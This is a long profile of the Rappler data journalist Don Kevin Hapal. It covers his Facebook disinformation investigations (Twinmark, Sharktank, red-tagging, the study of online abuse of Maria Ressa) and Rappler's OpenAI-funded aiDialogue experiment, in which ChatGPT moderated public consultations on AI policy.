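# Don Kevin Hapal: career and work at Rappler

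## His career, from digital communications to head of data and innovation

Don Kevin Hapal is a Filipino journalist who has led the data team at Rappler, an online news organisation in Manila, since at least 2021. He began by researching political propaganda on Facebook. Since 2023 he has also worked on uses of artificial intelligence in a newsroom, including an AI that moderates public consultations and a chatbot that answers questions from Rappler's reporting. Rappler relied heavily on Facebook for its readers, spent years documenting how propagandists exploited it, and then set out to build its own platform. Hapal contributed to all of this, but he nearly always worked in a team, and public sources seldom separate his contributions from his colleagues'.

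Rappler's founders formed the company in July 2011 and launched its website in January 2012. The name combines "rap", in the sense of discussing, with "ripple". Rappler says its business rests on journalism, community and technology, and the focus on technology helps explain why a news site employs data scientists. Their work is partly data journalism, which is reporting based on the analysis of datasets, such as a large collection of Facebook posts. Much of this work concerns disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose. The newer projects rely on large language models, like the one behind ChatGPT, which are AI systems trained on text to write and summarise language.

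### From communications to disinformation research

Hapal's first media job was as a digital communications specialist at Rappler. He then took charge of Balikbayan, Rappler's section for migrant workers and other Filipinos overseas. "Balikbayan" is the Filipino word for someone who comes home from abroad.

Hapal first encountered data journalism while researching and writing about social media and propaganda, according to Rappler's *About Don Kevin Hapal*. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds reporting, writes in its profile *Don Kevin Hapal* that he was part of the team that pioneered disinformation research at Rappler and that he helped devise the newsroom's digital forensics methods. These methods use public traces to work out how accounts behave and who might be behind them. His articles from this period covered state-sponsored propaganda, online harassment of journalists,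 and red-tagging, the practice of publicly branding a person or group as communist or terrorist. Rappler credits one of his investigations with prompting one of Facebook's largest removals of a network of pages and accounts.

His biographies don't give the years of these early posts. He must have held them between 2011, when the company began, and May 2021, when he was already running the data team.

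That later date comes from *Announcing the 2021 Executive Leadership Class* (2021), in which the Asian American Journalists Association (AAJA) named him among 37 journalists on its Executive Leadership Program, a management course for mid-level and senior newsroom staff. The course ran online from 24 May to 14 August and, for the first time, brought together fellows from the United States and Asia. Ryan Macasero, who headed Rappler's bureau in the Visayas, the central islands of the Philippines, was in the same class.

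Hapal's titles "Head of Data" and "Head of Data and Innovation" probably refer to the same job, sometimes abbreviated, rather than two successive positions. In 2021, the association listed him as "Journalist / Head for Data, Rappler" and, directly below, as Rappler's Head of Data and Innovation. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI*, a page posted in November 2023 about an event where teams with OpenAI grants presented their projects, uses "Head of Data". DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI* uses the longer title. In that interview, Hapal looks back on the OpenAI project, so it cannot be much older than the end of 2023.

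No published biography of Hapal states where he studied, or what.

### What the data unit does

Rappler describes his team as data analysts who serve the organisation and its "partners". They help with brand strategy (how an organisation wants the public to see it), content strategy (what to publish, for whom and where) and marketing campaigns. They also write playbooks for audience development, which means finding readers and getting them to come back.

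An article by Hapal, in *Why readers leave (and what we're building about it)*, gives some idea of how an analyst approaches that last task. He breaks a site's traffic into three factors:

pageviews = users × sessions per user × views per session

A session is one visit. A site with 100,000 monthly users who each visit twice a month and open 1.5 pages per visit gets 300,000 pageviews a month. If better links between stories raise pages per visit to 1.8, the total rises to 360,000 with no new readers. Under this formula, anyone who proposes a new feature has to name the factor it should change, and can then check whether it did. Hapal applies the formula to Rappler's own site, but it isn't specific to news, and a partner with a website could use it just as well.

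Rappler does not specify who the partners are. Newsrooms do not normally produce marketing campaigns, so some of the partners are presumably paying clients. Hapal told DW Akademie that Rappler had earned money from "AI-powered market research", an offshoot of its work on AI-moderated discussions, though he gave no figures. The arrangement is awkward because the head of a team that advises organisations on their image also investigates how political actors manipulate theirs. Rappler does not explain in its description of the team how it keeps the two apart. But a news site that cannot count on Facebook for readers needs other income, and it can sell its skill in analysing online audiences.

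On the editorial side, data staff including Hapal and Dylan Salcedo work with Rappler's Digital Forensics Team, a group of journalists and data scientists who study disinformation. Salcedo, a physics graduate, joined Rappler as a data scientist in September 2020. According to Rappler's *About Dylan Salcedo*, he investigates trends in disinformation, and Rappler uses this kind of analysis to help journalists interpret their findings. Whether Salcedo reports to Hapal is not public.

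By 2023 the data staff were also designing AI tools. That year Rappler entered the AI in Journalism Challenge, a three-month competition for newsroom projects. Rappler (2023) reported that 113 newsrooms applied, 12 got places in August, and five remained after a pitching session in October. Rappler won the final on 9 November at a journalism festival in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Hapal represented it there with Matthew Yuching and Gilian Uy, a data scientist who is also listed with him on OpenAI's list of speakers.

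### The Pulitzer Center grant

The clearest example of Hapal's own reporting in these years is a project that the Pulitzer Center funded and published in February 2023. It covered the SOGIE Equality Bill, a proposed Philippine law against discrimination based on sexual orientation, gender identity or expression. Legislators filed the first version in 2000. The House of Representatives passed a later version in 2017, but it stalled in the Senate, where by May 2019 it had spent longer under questioning from senators than any other bill in the country's history.

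Rainforest Journalism Fund's *PRIDE and Prejudice* (2023) sets out Hapal's plan to trace falsehoods about the bill and find out how they affected its chances. He proposed using natural language processing and network analysis. Natural language processing, the analysis of text by software, sorted Facebook posts by theme. Network analysis maps pages and accounts as points and their connections as lines, which reveals clusters of pages pushing the same material.

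He published two stories. The second, the Pulitzer Center's *Disinformation on SOGIE Bill Spreads As Filipino Queers Face Real-World Discrimination* (2023), traces the organised online opposition back to August 2019, when a mall janitor stopped Gretchen Custodio Diez, a transgender woman, from using the women's toilet. Diez streamed the confrontation live on Facebook, and police arrested her. The video revived the campaign for the bill but also provoked its opponents, who began to form communities on Facebook. Within a month, these communities were as large as the supporters' network.

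Religious pages and groups were at the centre of the opposing network. They drew on existing political networks, with help from propagandists such as Mocha Uson, a blogger who supported former president Rodrigo Duterte. Their main theme was religious freedom, and much of what circulated on that theme was false. One post warned that anyone who insulted a gay person would face prison and a fine of 500,000 pesos. No Senate version of the bill contained such a penalty, but Facebook users shared the post more than 16,000 times before fact-checkers reviewed it.

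Hapal also found that the posts against the bill that spread furthest were those quoting LGBT personalities who opposed it, such as the celebrity hairdresser Ricky Reyes. This finding is harder to attribute to disinformation, because a sincere opinion is not a falsehood that a fact-checker can correct.

There is little evidence that the online campaign decided the bill's fate. On 8 February 2023 the Senate majority leader, Joel Villanueva, brought a bag of letters from religious groups to the podium and got the bill sent back to committee. Hapal reports this alongside the online campaign, and the two are clearly part of the same movement. But churches were lobbying senators long before 2019, and Villanueva, the son of a prominent evangelist, may not have needed a Facebook network to persuade him. Hapal also does not state in this story how many posts he analysed or how he chose the pages,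 so an outsider could not repeat the analysis from it. The work does document well who made up the opposition and what claims they spread.

A note at the end of the story credits TheNerve as a collaborator and describes it as a Manila consultancy specialising in data analysis. The firm also appears later in Hapal's career.

### Maria Ressa and Gemma Mendoza

Maria Ressa is one of two senior colleagues who recur in accounts of Hapal's work. She is Rappler's chief executive and public voice, and a winner of the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. In 2025 she spoke at the opening of the Kuala Lumpur conference held by GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists. Her connection with Hapal's work is mostly strategic. In remarks published by GIJN, she argued that digital news has no future unless news organisations build their own technology, because otherwise technology companies control whether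 readers reach them. Hapal's work on Rappler's Communities app, where readers can talk to each other away from Facebook, follows from that argument. Ressa was also a listed speaker at the OpenAI event in 2023, with Hapal, Uy and Mendoza.

Gemma Mendoza's work is much closer to his. She is Rappler's head of digital services and its lead researcher on disinformation and platforms. According to Rappler's *About Gemma B. Mendoza*, she took a history degree in 1994, worked at the Philippine Senate for five years and then became a reporter. She joined the investigative magazine Newsbreak in 2001 and managed its move from print to the web five years later. She went on to edit the news website of ABS-CBN, a large broadcaster. She helped start what became Rappler, launching its Facebook page Move.PH in 2011. Mendoza wrote in a newsletter that since the launch she had worked closely with the technology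 and data teams on systems that use data to produce content in bulk, such as pages of election results.

Mendoza's and Hapal's responsibilities overlap most in disinformation research. Mendoza leads all of that work, including fact-checking and community workshops. Hapal helped devise the forensic methods and leads analysts. That makes Mendoza the senior figure in the field at Rappler, but no public source shows whether he reports to her.

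### His position in 2026

Hapal's two fullest biographies disagree about whether he still leads Rappler's data team, and neither is good evidence of his role in 2026. Rappler's says he "now" leads it, but AAJA printed nearly the same sentence in its 2021 announcement, so that wording is at least five years old. The Pulitzer Center's profile describes his leadership in the past tense. It includes the 2021 fellowship and may well date from the grant. If it does, the past tense was premature or imprecise, because OpenAI still listed him as Head of Data on a page it posted nine months after the stories appeared.

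Later evidence suggests that Hapal was affiliated with both Rappler and The Nerve, which Rappler describes as a digital forensics consultancy that grew out of its own disinformation research. In May 2026 Rappler advertised its training arm, RappLearn, which sells courses to companies, universities and civic groups, including a masterclass for executives on generative AI and a module on writing an AI policy. The advertisement survives as a copy on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, titled *Learn from Rappler's award-winning journalists and experts* (2026). It names Mendoza, Hapal and Rappler's head of training, Chay Hofileña, as the three core trainers, and introduces Hapal as an expert in AI strategy and digital forensics "from The Nerve".

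Hapal most likely works for both Rappler and the consultancy, The Nerve. Rappler's introduction of him as being from The Nerve could mean that he had left the newsroom, but in the same year he signed his article on why readers leave "Don Kevin Hapal, Rappler". The article was a progress report on a current Rappler product, written for the JournalismAI Innovation Challenge, a nine-month programme run from the London School of Economics. Rappler won one of the programme's 12 places, out of 373 applications, according to a text that MEXC reposted in early 2026.

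His exact title is less certain. *Smaller Newsrooms Can Adopt AI Through Partnerships, Rappler Data Chief Says*, a story on the Cambodian news site Kiripost that was online by November 2026, has a summary that mentions "Rappler's Chief Data Officer" without a name. This is probably Hapal, since the subject fits him and the accompanying picture's file name is "keven_1". The title would be new for him, as the last one that any source attaches to him by name is Head of Data and Innovation.

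## Tracing disinformation networks with data

In December 2017 Rappler published a series on Trending News Portal (TNP), a Philippine website that repackaged viral stories and, from 2016, praised President Rodrigo Duterte and attacked his critics. According to Hapal's Rappler staff biography, one of his investigations led Facebook to remove 220 pages, 73 accounts and 29 Instagram accounts. Those figures match the ban on TNP's owner, so Hapal almost certainly wrote at least part of the series, though it is unclear from the biography whether he had co-authors.

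### From one blogger's links to a company

The series began with Mocha Uson, a pro-Duterte blogger who was then an assistant secretary in the president's communications office and had 5 million Facebook followers. Reporters counted Uson's links to websites over a year. Uson linked most often to TNP, more than 500 times. In another story, Rappler gave the number as 555, well above Uson's links to mainstream news and government sites combined.

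To find out when TNP turned political, Rappler used software to copy the headlines on its Facebook page in bulk and ranked the 20 most common keywords in each year from 2015. Show business and viral videos dominated at first. Stories about Duterte appeared in March 2016, during the presidential campaign, and from April he was TNP's main subject. Uson started sharing its stories that month. Reactions, comments and shares on the page grew fivefold between 2015 and 2016. Rappler did not claim to know whether the change was deliberate. A commercial motive would fit the dates as well as a political one, since a site that depends on clicks for income will cover whoever attracts them.

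Some of the political stories were false. In June 2016, for example, TNP reported on a viral photo that supposedly showed Leni Robredo, the incoming vice president, marrying a "leftist" first husband, but the couple in the photo were a stranger's parents.

Rappler then compared TNP's posts with those of other pages. Nine of these pages, mostly fan pages for celebrities and pro-Duterte politicians, often posted TNP's stories within minutes and with the same caption. They had about 19 million followers between them, though many people probably followed several. At 2:30 am on 29 May 2017, for example, TNP's page posted a story in which a supposed political scientist attacked former president Fidel Ramos for criticising Duterte. Two other pages, one for supporters of the police chief Ronald dela Rosa and one for supporters of the politician Alan Peter Cayetano, posted it at the same time with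 the same Filipino caption, which began "I'm speechless!"

Rappler called such matches "organically impossible" and concluded that the pages either were connected or had the same managers. "Impossible" is a little too strong for a single match, because software can copy a new post to another page within a minute. But three unconnected administrators are very unlikely to choose the same words and the same minute by chance, and Rappler found similar matches going back to 2014. The matches are good evidence of coordination but much weaker evidence of common ownership, because a page's owner may take money to post what someone else supplies. They also don't implicate dela Rosa or Cayetano, since anyone can start a fan page.

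Rappler searched public records to find TNP's owner. Company filings led to Twinmark Media Enterprises, which five people had registered in October 2016. Domain records, which list who registered a web address, connected one of the five to at least nine sites. Rappler also looked up the sites' Google AdSense IDs, which publishers add to their pages so that Google can pay them for the advertisements it places there. Ten more websites had the same ID as two known Twinmark sites, so their advertising money went to the same recipient.

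A shared code identifies who gets paid, which isn't always who writes or edits. VERA Files, another Philippine fact-checking newsroom, examined 139 websites that had published false stories and found that almost half shared 22 codes. It concluded only that one person or organisation "may" be behind each group. Rappler had stronger evidence on Twinmark because a former Twinmark writer said he had worked on two of the ten extra sites. He also described a team of four writers who had to produce 25 rewritten stories a day with almost no checking. The bloggers Noemi and Alvin Nieto had already done some of the AdSense tracing by running a search on the code of another site that Uson often shared, and Rappler credited them.

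Public data gave a much less accurate picture of Twinmark's income. The series quoted an estimate, based on web traffic, of about 83,000 pesos (roughly $1,650) a month for TNP's site. In ABS-CBN News' *Twinmark Media earned millions of dollars before Facebook takedown*, a member of Twinmark's management said the company had made as much as $100,000 in a month from one Facebook page. That money came from Instant Articles, which opened inside Facebook with advertisements, so an estimate based on visits to the website would have missed it.

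### Who gets the credit for Facebook's ban

Facebook banned Twinmark and all its subsidiaries on 11 January 2019. About 43 million accounts followed at least one of the 220 pages it removed. Rappler described the removal as Facebook's biggest single action of this kind in the Philippines.

In *Banning Twinmark Media Enterprises in the Philippines from Facebook*, Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, cited fake accounts, spam, the sale of access to pages, and "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as reasons for the ban. Facebook uses the last term for accounts or pages that work together while hiding who runs them, whether or not their posts are false. After a later Philippine takedown, Tordesillas (2019) quoted Gleicher as saying that Facebook had acted because people "coordinated with one another and used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves". Under this rule, a network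 that hides who runs it can lose its pages even if it posts only harmless celebrity gossip, while someone who spreads lies alone and under their own name does not break it. Rappler had criticised TNP largely for false and unchecked stories, but TNP's synchronised captions were closer to what Facebook punished than the falsehoods Rappler had fact-checked.

The available evidence does not support the statement in Hapal's biography that his piece "led to" the ban. Facebook's inquiry began in November 2018, 11 months after Rappler's two-part report. Gleicher attributed the inquiry to the discovery that Twinmark was selling administrator rights to pages it had created, a practice the report did not mention. His announcement does not mention Rappler. On the day of the ban, Rappler reported only that its own investigation had come first.

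The series may still have influenced Facebook's action against Twinmark, which it had exposed a year earlier. Rappler was one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, and Facebook did not always explain where its leads came from. After an earlier removal of Philippine pages, in October 2018, Rappler noted that Facebook had neither disclosed how it chose the pages nor tied the decision to information from its partners.

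Rappler reported in late 2020 that sites linked to Twinmark had been active on Facebook again within a month of the ban. Reporters had a tip, a partial list of sites from a former employee, and the advertising codes. Two active celebrity-news sites had the same AdSense code as old Twinmark sites. Those two also shared a Google Analytics ID, which a site's owner uses to measure traffic, with 11 other active sites, and Rappler concluded that all 11 belonged to the network. Each extra step in linking sites this way adds some room for error. Rappler separately listed nine sites that kept sharing Twinmark's material but had no matching ID.

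Internal documents also showed that Twinmark rented other people's pages to promote its stories. One operator received 9,000 pesos a month for a single page in 2017, and payments to another reached 90,000. Some of the identical captions of 2017 may therefore have come from paid partners rather than from pages that Twinmark owned. When Rappler asked Facebook about the revived network, Facebook removed some of the pages and confirmed that they had links to the banned company. This removal was smaller than the earlier one, but Rappler's inquiry clearly prompted it.

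### Sharktank

Rappler tracked the revived network with Sharktank, its database of public Facebook posts and comments. The database grew out of a series on political trolling that Rappler published in October 2016. For that series, according to GIJN, Rappler identified 26 fake accounts influencing nearly three million others. Rappler began by collecting posts from the public groups those accounts followed, and named the database for the vicious language in the posts. By March 2018 it was monitoring more than 400 connected groups and pages.

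Hapal, Mendoza and their colleague Wayne Manuel contributed to a review of attacks on the press, for which Rappler used the database to trace the spread of "presstitute", a blend of "press" and "prostitute". Uson posted a meme defining the word at 4:45 am on 27 August 2016. Peter Tiu Laviña, who had been Duterte's campaign spokesman, used it 17 minutes later. One account had put the word in 43 posts two days earlier, but it spread widely only after Uson and Laviña used it. It eventually appeared in 194 of the 285 groups that Rappler checked. At its peak, users wrote it in almost 1,200 comments in a day.

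The timing is good evidence that well-known supporters popularised the insult, but a gap of 17 minutes is not enough to show whether Uson and Laviña had agreed on it beforehand. Sharktank started with groups that fake accounts had chosen, so its early figures come from places where propaganda was already circulating and are not a fair sample of what Filipinos in general were posting.

### The study of attacks on Maria Ressa

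Sharktank later supplied most of the Facebook data for a study of the online abuse of Maria Ressa. Julie Posetti, Diana Maynard and Kalina Bontcheva wrote the study, which the Washington-based International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) published in March 2021 with the University of Sheffield and Rappler. Hapal and Dylan Salcedo are credited as Rappler "social media analytics staff" who helped to collect, analyse and visualise the data.

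ICFJ's *Maria Ressa* (2021) draws on nearly 400,000 tweets from December 2019 to February 2021 and about 57,000 Facebook posts and comments from 2016 to 2021. Some 9,400 of the Facebook items were comments on Ressa's own page. The rest came from Sharktank, which by January 2021 held about 471 million posts and 445 million comments. Language-analysis software picked out abusive messages and sorted them by type. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, mapped the accounts tweeting about Ressa around the time of her conviction for online libel in June 2020. The study also draws on interviews with Ressa and her colleagues.

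Almost 60% of the abuse attacked Ressa's credibility as a journalist, often by calling her a liar or the "Queen of Fake News". Just over 40% was personal, and 14% of all abuse was sexist, misogynistic or sexually explicit. On Ressa's Facebook page, 54% of comments were attacks and 4% were supportive.

These figures almost certainly understate the amount of abuse. The software worked mainly on English or a mixture of English and Tagalog, and the researchers estimated that it caught only about half of the abusive messages in English. They also had no access to private messages on Facebook, where Ressa said she received the worst threats. The percentages are uncertain too, because abuse written entirely in Filipino may follow a different pattern. Computer scientists at Sheffield collected and analysed the tweets and found a similar split, with 56% of the abuse targeting Ressa's credibility and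 44% personal. This helps answer the possible objection that Rappler was supplying data about attacks on its own chief executive.

Graphika also found signs of organisation. Over nine days, more than 40 pro-Duterte accounts each mentioned Ressa over 30 times, and many of the accounts attacking her were new and had few followers. ICFJ says this may indicate that accounts were created in bulk. It says more confidently that the abuse created an "enabling environment" for Ressa's prosecution. A pro-Duterte blogger launched the hashtag #ArrestMariaRessa in May 2017, and police arrested Ressa in February 2019. Ressa's lawyer Caoilfhionn Gallagher believes that the online hostility made the government's decisions easier. That is plausible, but the study has no evidence from inside the government about why officials brought the charges.

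### Red-tagging

The Philippine Supreme Court has described red-tagging as a strategy that state agents use against perceived enemies. Holding communist beliefs is legal in the Philippines, but taking up arms with the New People's Army (NPA), the communist guerrilla force, is illegal. Red-tagging blurs that distinction and can expose people to surveillance, arrest or violence.

Hapal's most substantial signed work on the subject is *New war*, an article written with Raisa Serafica, who led Rappler's civic engagement unit. Its data run to August 2021, and it appeared before Duterte left office in June 2022. They started with a set of Facebook posts attacking activists and a list of the pages responsible. They used language-analysis software to find words that often accompanied red-tagging, such as "NPA", and tracked posts containing those words from January 2016. They then mapped the pages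 and groups, placing those that shared material from the same sources close together.

Red-tagging posts surged in 2018, after peace talks with the communists collapsed, and peaked in 2020 as the government introduced a new anti-terrorism law. The official page of the NTF-ELCAC, a task force Duterte created to end the insurgency, was at the centre of the main cluster. Military pages, pro-Duterte bloggers and a religious broadcaster also supplied material. Hapal and Serafica found that far more pages and groups shared the task force's posts than those of Karapatan, a human rights organisation at least 16 of whose members had been killed since 2016.

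The map is better evidence than the timeline. A word like "NPA" also appears in ordinary reports of fighting, and Hapal and Serafica acknowledge that their search picked up some of those reports. Part of the increase in the timeline may therefore reflect news about the conflict. The map is based on who shared whose posts, so its pattern is harder to attribute to news coverage.

The article's boldest claim is that online attacks are directly connected to killings. Its main example is Zara Alvarez, a Karapatan paralegal whom the government had listed as a terrorist. Unidentified men shot her dead in August 2020, and her colleagues then received anonymous messages that read "You're next." They had good reason to take the online attacks seriously, but Hapal and Serafica do not identify the killers or show that Facebook posts influenced them. Alvarez had also faced threats offline, including posters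 with her face on them.

Other investigations support the article's account of official involvement. In August 2020 Rappler used Sharktank to find hundreds of posts from red-tagging pages that local police had shared. The following month Facebook removed a network with links to the Philippine military. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an American group that studies online influence campaigns, analysed the removed pages in *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to the Philippine military* (2020). In an editor's note, DFRLab acknowledged Rappler's investigations of the network and said that the disclosure depended on the network's targets speaking up. Rappler has a stronger claim to credit here than in the Twinmark case, although the note does not mention Hapal.

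Red-tagging outlasted Duterte's presidency and was still widespread in 2026, according to DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign, target the same Philippine Facebook* (2026). Tsek.ph, a Philippine fact-checking project, has also found new pages that target left-wing politicians with deepfakes, which are realistic fake video or audio made with AI.

### The Digital Forensics Team

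Rappler set up its Digital Forensics Team in 2021. In Rappler's appeal for paying members early the next year, Hapal explained that the newsroom had studied disinformation since 2015 and was now stepping up the work, partly because of the coming presidential election. He called the election "a pivotal moment in history that will decide our fate as a nation" and hoped the team's stories would help voters know the candidates, including "their truths and untruths".

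The appeal gave a recent example, which Rappler credited to its whole data and research team. In December 2021, Twitter accounts attacked Ressa for sharing a story about the unfinished Oxford studies of Ferdinand Marcos Jr., a candidate for president. The team found that the accounts were newly created and belonged to a network that had made the hashtag #LabanMarcos trend the day before a ruling on whether Marcos could stand. Twitter later removed more than 300 accounts from the network. Such a network can make a view look more popular than it is, which could distort an online public consultation as easily as it distorts trending topics.

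This kind of work requires bulk access to posts, which has become harder to get. For its 2020 story on police pages, Rappler supplemented Sharktank with CrowdTangle, a free monitoring tool that Facebook owned and has since closed. The Filipino reporter Cristina Chi, who investigated pro-Duterte networks after Duterte's arrest in 2025, told GIJN that she now has to search Facebook by hand.

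## The OpenAI-funded experiment in public consultation on AI

In 2023, after tracking what people posted on Facebook, Hapal and four colleagues ran an experiment that consulted people on how to govern AI, using an AI as the moderator. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, funded the experiment.

### The grant programme

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 each through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. OpenAI asked teams to design and test a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision by a transparent method. It suggested questions such as when, if ever, an AI assistant should give medical advice, and whom an AI should draw when a user asks only for a picture of "a CEO".

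OpenAI did not promise to follow the results. It wrote that progress on the process mattered more than the answers. It expected each team to involve at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code for others to use.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 grant applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten, and Rappler learned in July that it was one of them. OpenAI (2023) lists the Rappler team as Gemma Mendoza, Gilian Uy, Don Kevin Hapal, Ogoy San Juan and Maria Ressa. Their project was called "Making AI Transparent and Accountable".

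As head of the data unit, Hapal probably had a large part in designing the project, but no public source credits him with any particular piece of it. He was a listed speaker when the teams presented their work at OpenAI in September 2023, and he later explained the project to an interviewer, always as something "we" did. Academic writers who discuss the project cite Rappler's account of it under Mendoza's name.

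### How a consultation worked

Rappler (2023) launched aiDialogue on 16 September at the Social Good Summit, a conference it hosts in Manila. aiDialogue was an online chat room for focus groups, which are small moderated discussions held to learn what people think and why. The moderator, "Rai", was ChatGPT prompted to play that role. Rappler later put a chatbot with the same name but a different purpose in its app.

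Rai put a question to the group, and participants typed their replies. It summarized the replies and asked follow-up questions, then drafted policy ideas from the conversation and its summaries. According to Lazar and Manuali's *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), participants voted on these ideas individually.

Suppose Rai asked who should answer for a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. One participant might blame the company and another the user who trusted it. Rai could point out the disagreement, ask whether a warning label would change anyone's mind, and finish with a draft rule that companies must label medical answers. (This example is invented, as Rappler's articles on the project don't reproduce a session.)

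Participants were anonymous. Rappler said this was to protect privacy, reduce name-calling and keep people on the subject. Francis Allan Angelo, a newspaper columnist in Iloilo City who took part in a session, reprinted these reasons in *Artificial intelligence takes PHL by storm* (2023).

Alongside the chat room, Rappler ran spoken discussions with human moderators. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, transcribed the recordings, and a language model could then summarise these discussions as it did the typed ones. *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an attendee's notes on the September presentations, mentions a third component, a "participatory survey", but neither of Rappler's articles on the results refers to it.

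Rappler mixed the formats because some people are more comfortable talking than typing, and an online-only process would have excluded those without the devices or skills for it. The team also wanted to know whether people express different views in writing than aloud. Its underlying hypothesis was that no single form of consultation would be enough for a technology likely to affect so many people in so many ways.

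That put Rappler somewhat at odds with its funder. In its call, OpenAI favoured processes that could grow to large numbers of people online, and acknowledged that this might sacrifice some benefits of meeting in person. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed all ten projects and found that most were variations on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They criticised the assumption that one procedure could suit everybody. They suggested that people who distrust AI may need a human moderator to take part at all, which Rappler's design already provided.

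Rappler also went against the preference for scale by putting people with similar demographics together in small private sessions. It argued that having fewer participants made it easier to trace each policy idea back to what someone had written. In the invented example, a researcher with eight participants could quickly check whether any of them had asked for warning labels, but with 800 would probably have to trust the model's summary. Checking was especially useful here because ChatGPT was summarising opinions on how to regulate systems like ChatGPT. There is no evidence that it softened any criticism, but someone reading only the policy ideas could not tell whether it had.

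### What the sessions found

By 19 October 2023, Rappler had held 15 consultations on aiDialogue, four of which combined human and AI moderation. The 15 consultations had produced 95 initial policy ideas.

The 95 ideas are weak evidence that language models can process text and speech to "capture views from diverse stakeholders", though Rappler took them as proof. A language model told to draft policy ideas will produce some even if participants give it little to work with, and two groups can express the same idea in different words. A better test would have compared the model's drafts with a human analyst's drafts from the same transcripts. The participants' votes might also have helped, but Rappler's articles give no tallies.

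They also contain little about the ideas themselves. Rappler mentions transparency as one of the participants' main concerns, and the notes from the September presentation list a draft policy on human oversight and liability.

Participants recognised that an AI moderator could reach more people, but more of them found the human-moderated discussions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy. Human moderators also made people feel heard. Rappler did not publish the numbers behind this comparison, and only four of the 15 consultations combined the two kinds of moderation. Participants may also have rated human moderators more favourably out of politeness, because the moderators were in the room. Still, people who come to chat with an AI are presumably more open to it than most, so their preference for humans is worth taking seriously.

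Whisper made mistakes in transcribing Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, three major Philippine languages, and some of these mistakes significantly changed what a participant had meant. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Assessment of Whisper AI as a Tagalog Language Transcription Tool* (2023) found that Whisper often transcribed Tagalog phrases as similar-sounding English ones. Every Tagalog recording in that test contained some English, which may have made the errors worse. Tagalog also has many respelled loanwords, such as "eleksyon" for "election". Filipinos often mix Tagalog and English when discussing technology, so Rappler's recordings were probably hard for Whisper to transcribe.

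Such errors are difficult to catch later, because a language model that receives a wrong but grammatical transcript can write a fluent summary of something nobody said. Rappler had added spoken discussions partly to include people whom technology had left behind, but the software garbled their words, while participants who could type in the chat room avoided the problem.

Rappler also found the model poor at drafting "enforceable constitutional policy ideas". In AI, a constitution is a written list of principles that developers train a model to follow. To enforce a principle such as "AI should be transparent", somebody has to decide what a company must disclose, to whom, and what happens if it refuses. Rappler concluded that human experts had to do that work. Another grant team, Collective Dialogues, found that people still saw an AI-assisted process as legitimate when experts edited the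 AI's clauses or the public had a final vote.

### What so small a sample can show

Rappler's articles don't give the number of participants. OpenAI expected 500, which would have required an average of 33 in each of the 15 consultations, far more than in a normal focus group. The project was probably well short of 500 in October, unless the separate human-moderated groups or the survey added hundreds.

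The participants were not a random sample either. Some were attending Rappler's summit or its travelling events. Others answered an open invitation from Rappler (2023) to sign up for one of two 90-minute online sessions on 17 October. Readers of a news site who volunteer to spend an evening discussing AI policy with a chatbot are likely to differ from other Filipinos in education, politics and interest in technology. Some of the other grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most teams had serious difficulty finding participants with little access to the internet.

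A sample like this can still reveal worries that a questionnaire writer would never have thought to ask about. It can also expose practical faults such as the Whisper errors, since a handful of recordings is enough to show that they happen. It can't show how many Filipinos share a view, or whether people who had never heard of Rappler would also prefer human moderators.

Rappler said in October that it would hold more in-person consultations and then update its report, but it does not seem to have published a final version. In January 2024 Rappler wrote that it had run "over a dozen" consultations between September and November, with participants from all over the Philippines, and that they had produced "at least 95" ideas, the same figure it gave in October. OpenAI's list of the projects also links to the October article as the team's report.

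### The risk of organised manipulation

Rappler presented its results with a warning that online mobs and disinformation networks, which had already learned to manipulate public opinion on social media, could also manipulate online consultations. It added that even surveys might be "merely measuring the impact of systemic manipulation".

This warning covers two problems that need different remedies. The first is fake participation. At its launch, aiDialogue was open to anyone who registered on its website, so networks like the one behind #LabanMarcos could register too. Anonymity makes fake participants harder for others to notice. Meeting in person or working through organisations that know their members largely prevents the problem. Ubuntu-AI, a grant project with African artists, worked through local groups and left them to vet individuals.

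The other problem is that real people may sincerely hold views they got from a propaganda campaign. Someone who has read for years on Facebook that human rights workers are terrorists will say so in an honest consultation, and checking their identity won't prevent that. A focus group is better than a questionnaire here because a moderator can ask where a belief came from and how the person would respond to evidence against it. It is not publicly known whether Rai ever asked such questions.

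### What OpenAI did with the results

In January 2024 OpenAI promised to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. It set up a "Collective Alignment" team to do this and to run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. In the announcement, OpenAI cited Rappler's trouble with Whisper as an example of how tools can work less well for people outside rich countries, even when a consultation includes them.

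That April, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the new team, said the team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into OpenAI's development processes. Lee's talk, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), described five of the ten projects in some detail, and Rappler's was not among them.

The clearest sign that public input had influenced OpenAI's rules came more than a year later, in *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to the same prompt and explain their choice. It compared their rankings with those of an AI that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People and the AI agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the document, some of which it adopted.

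The 2025 survey has some continuity with the 2023 grants. Tyna Eloundou, who co-wrote both the original call and the January 2024 announcement, was a core contributor to the survey, and one of its findings resembles Rappler's. When a researcher and an automated system each proposed rule changes from the participants' responses, the researcher caught a nuance about indirect suicidal intent that the system missed. But OpenAI's account of the survey does not mention the grants or Rappler, and the method was quite different, because participants individually judged ready-made answers instead of discussing a question together. Participants also had to be able to read English, which OpenAI acknowledged biased the sample, although they could explain their choices in their own language.

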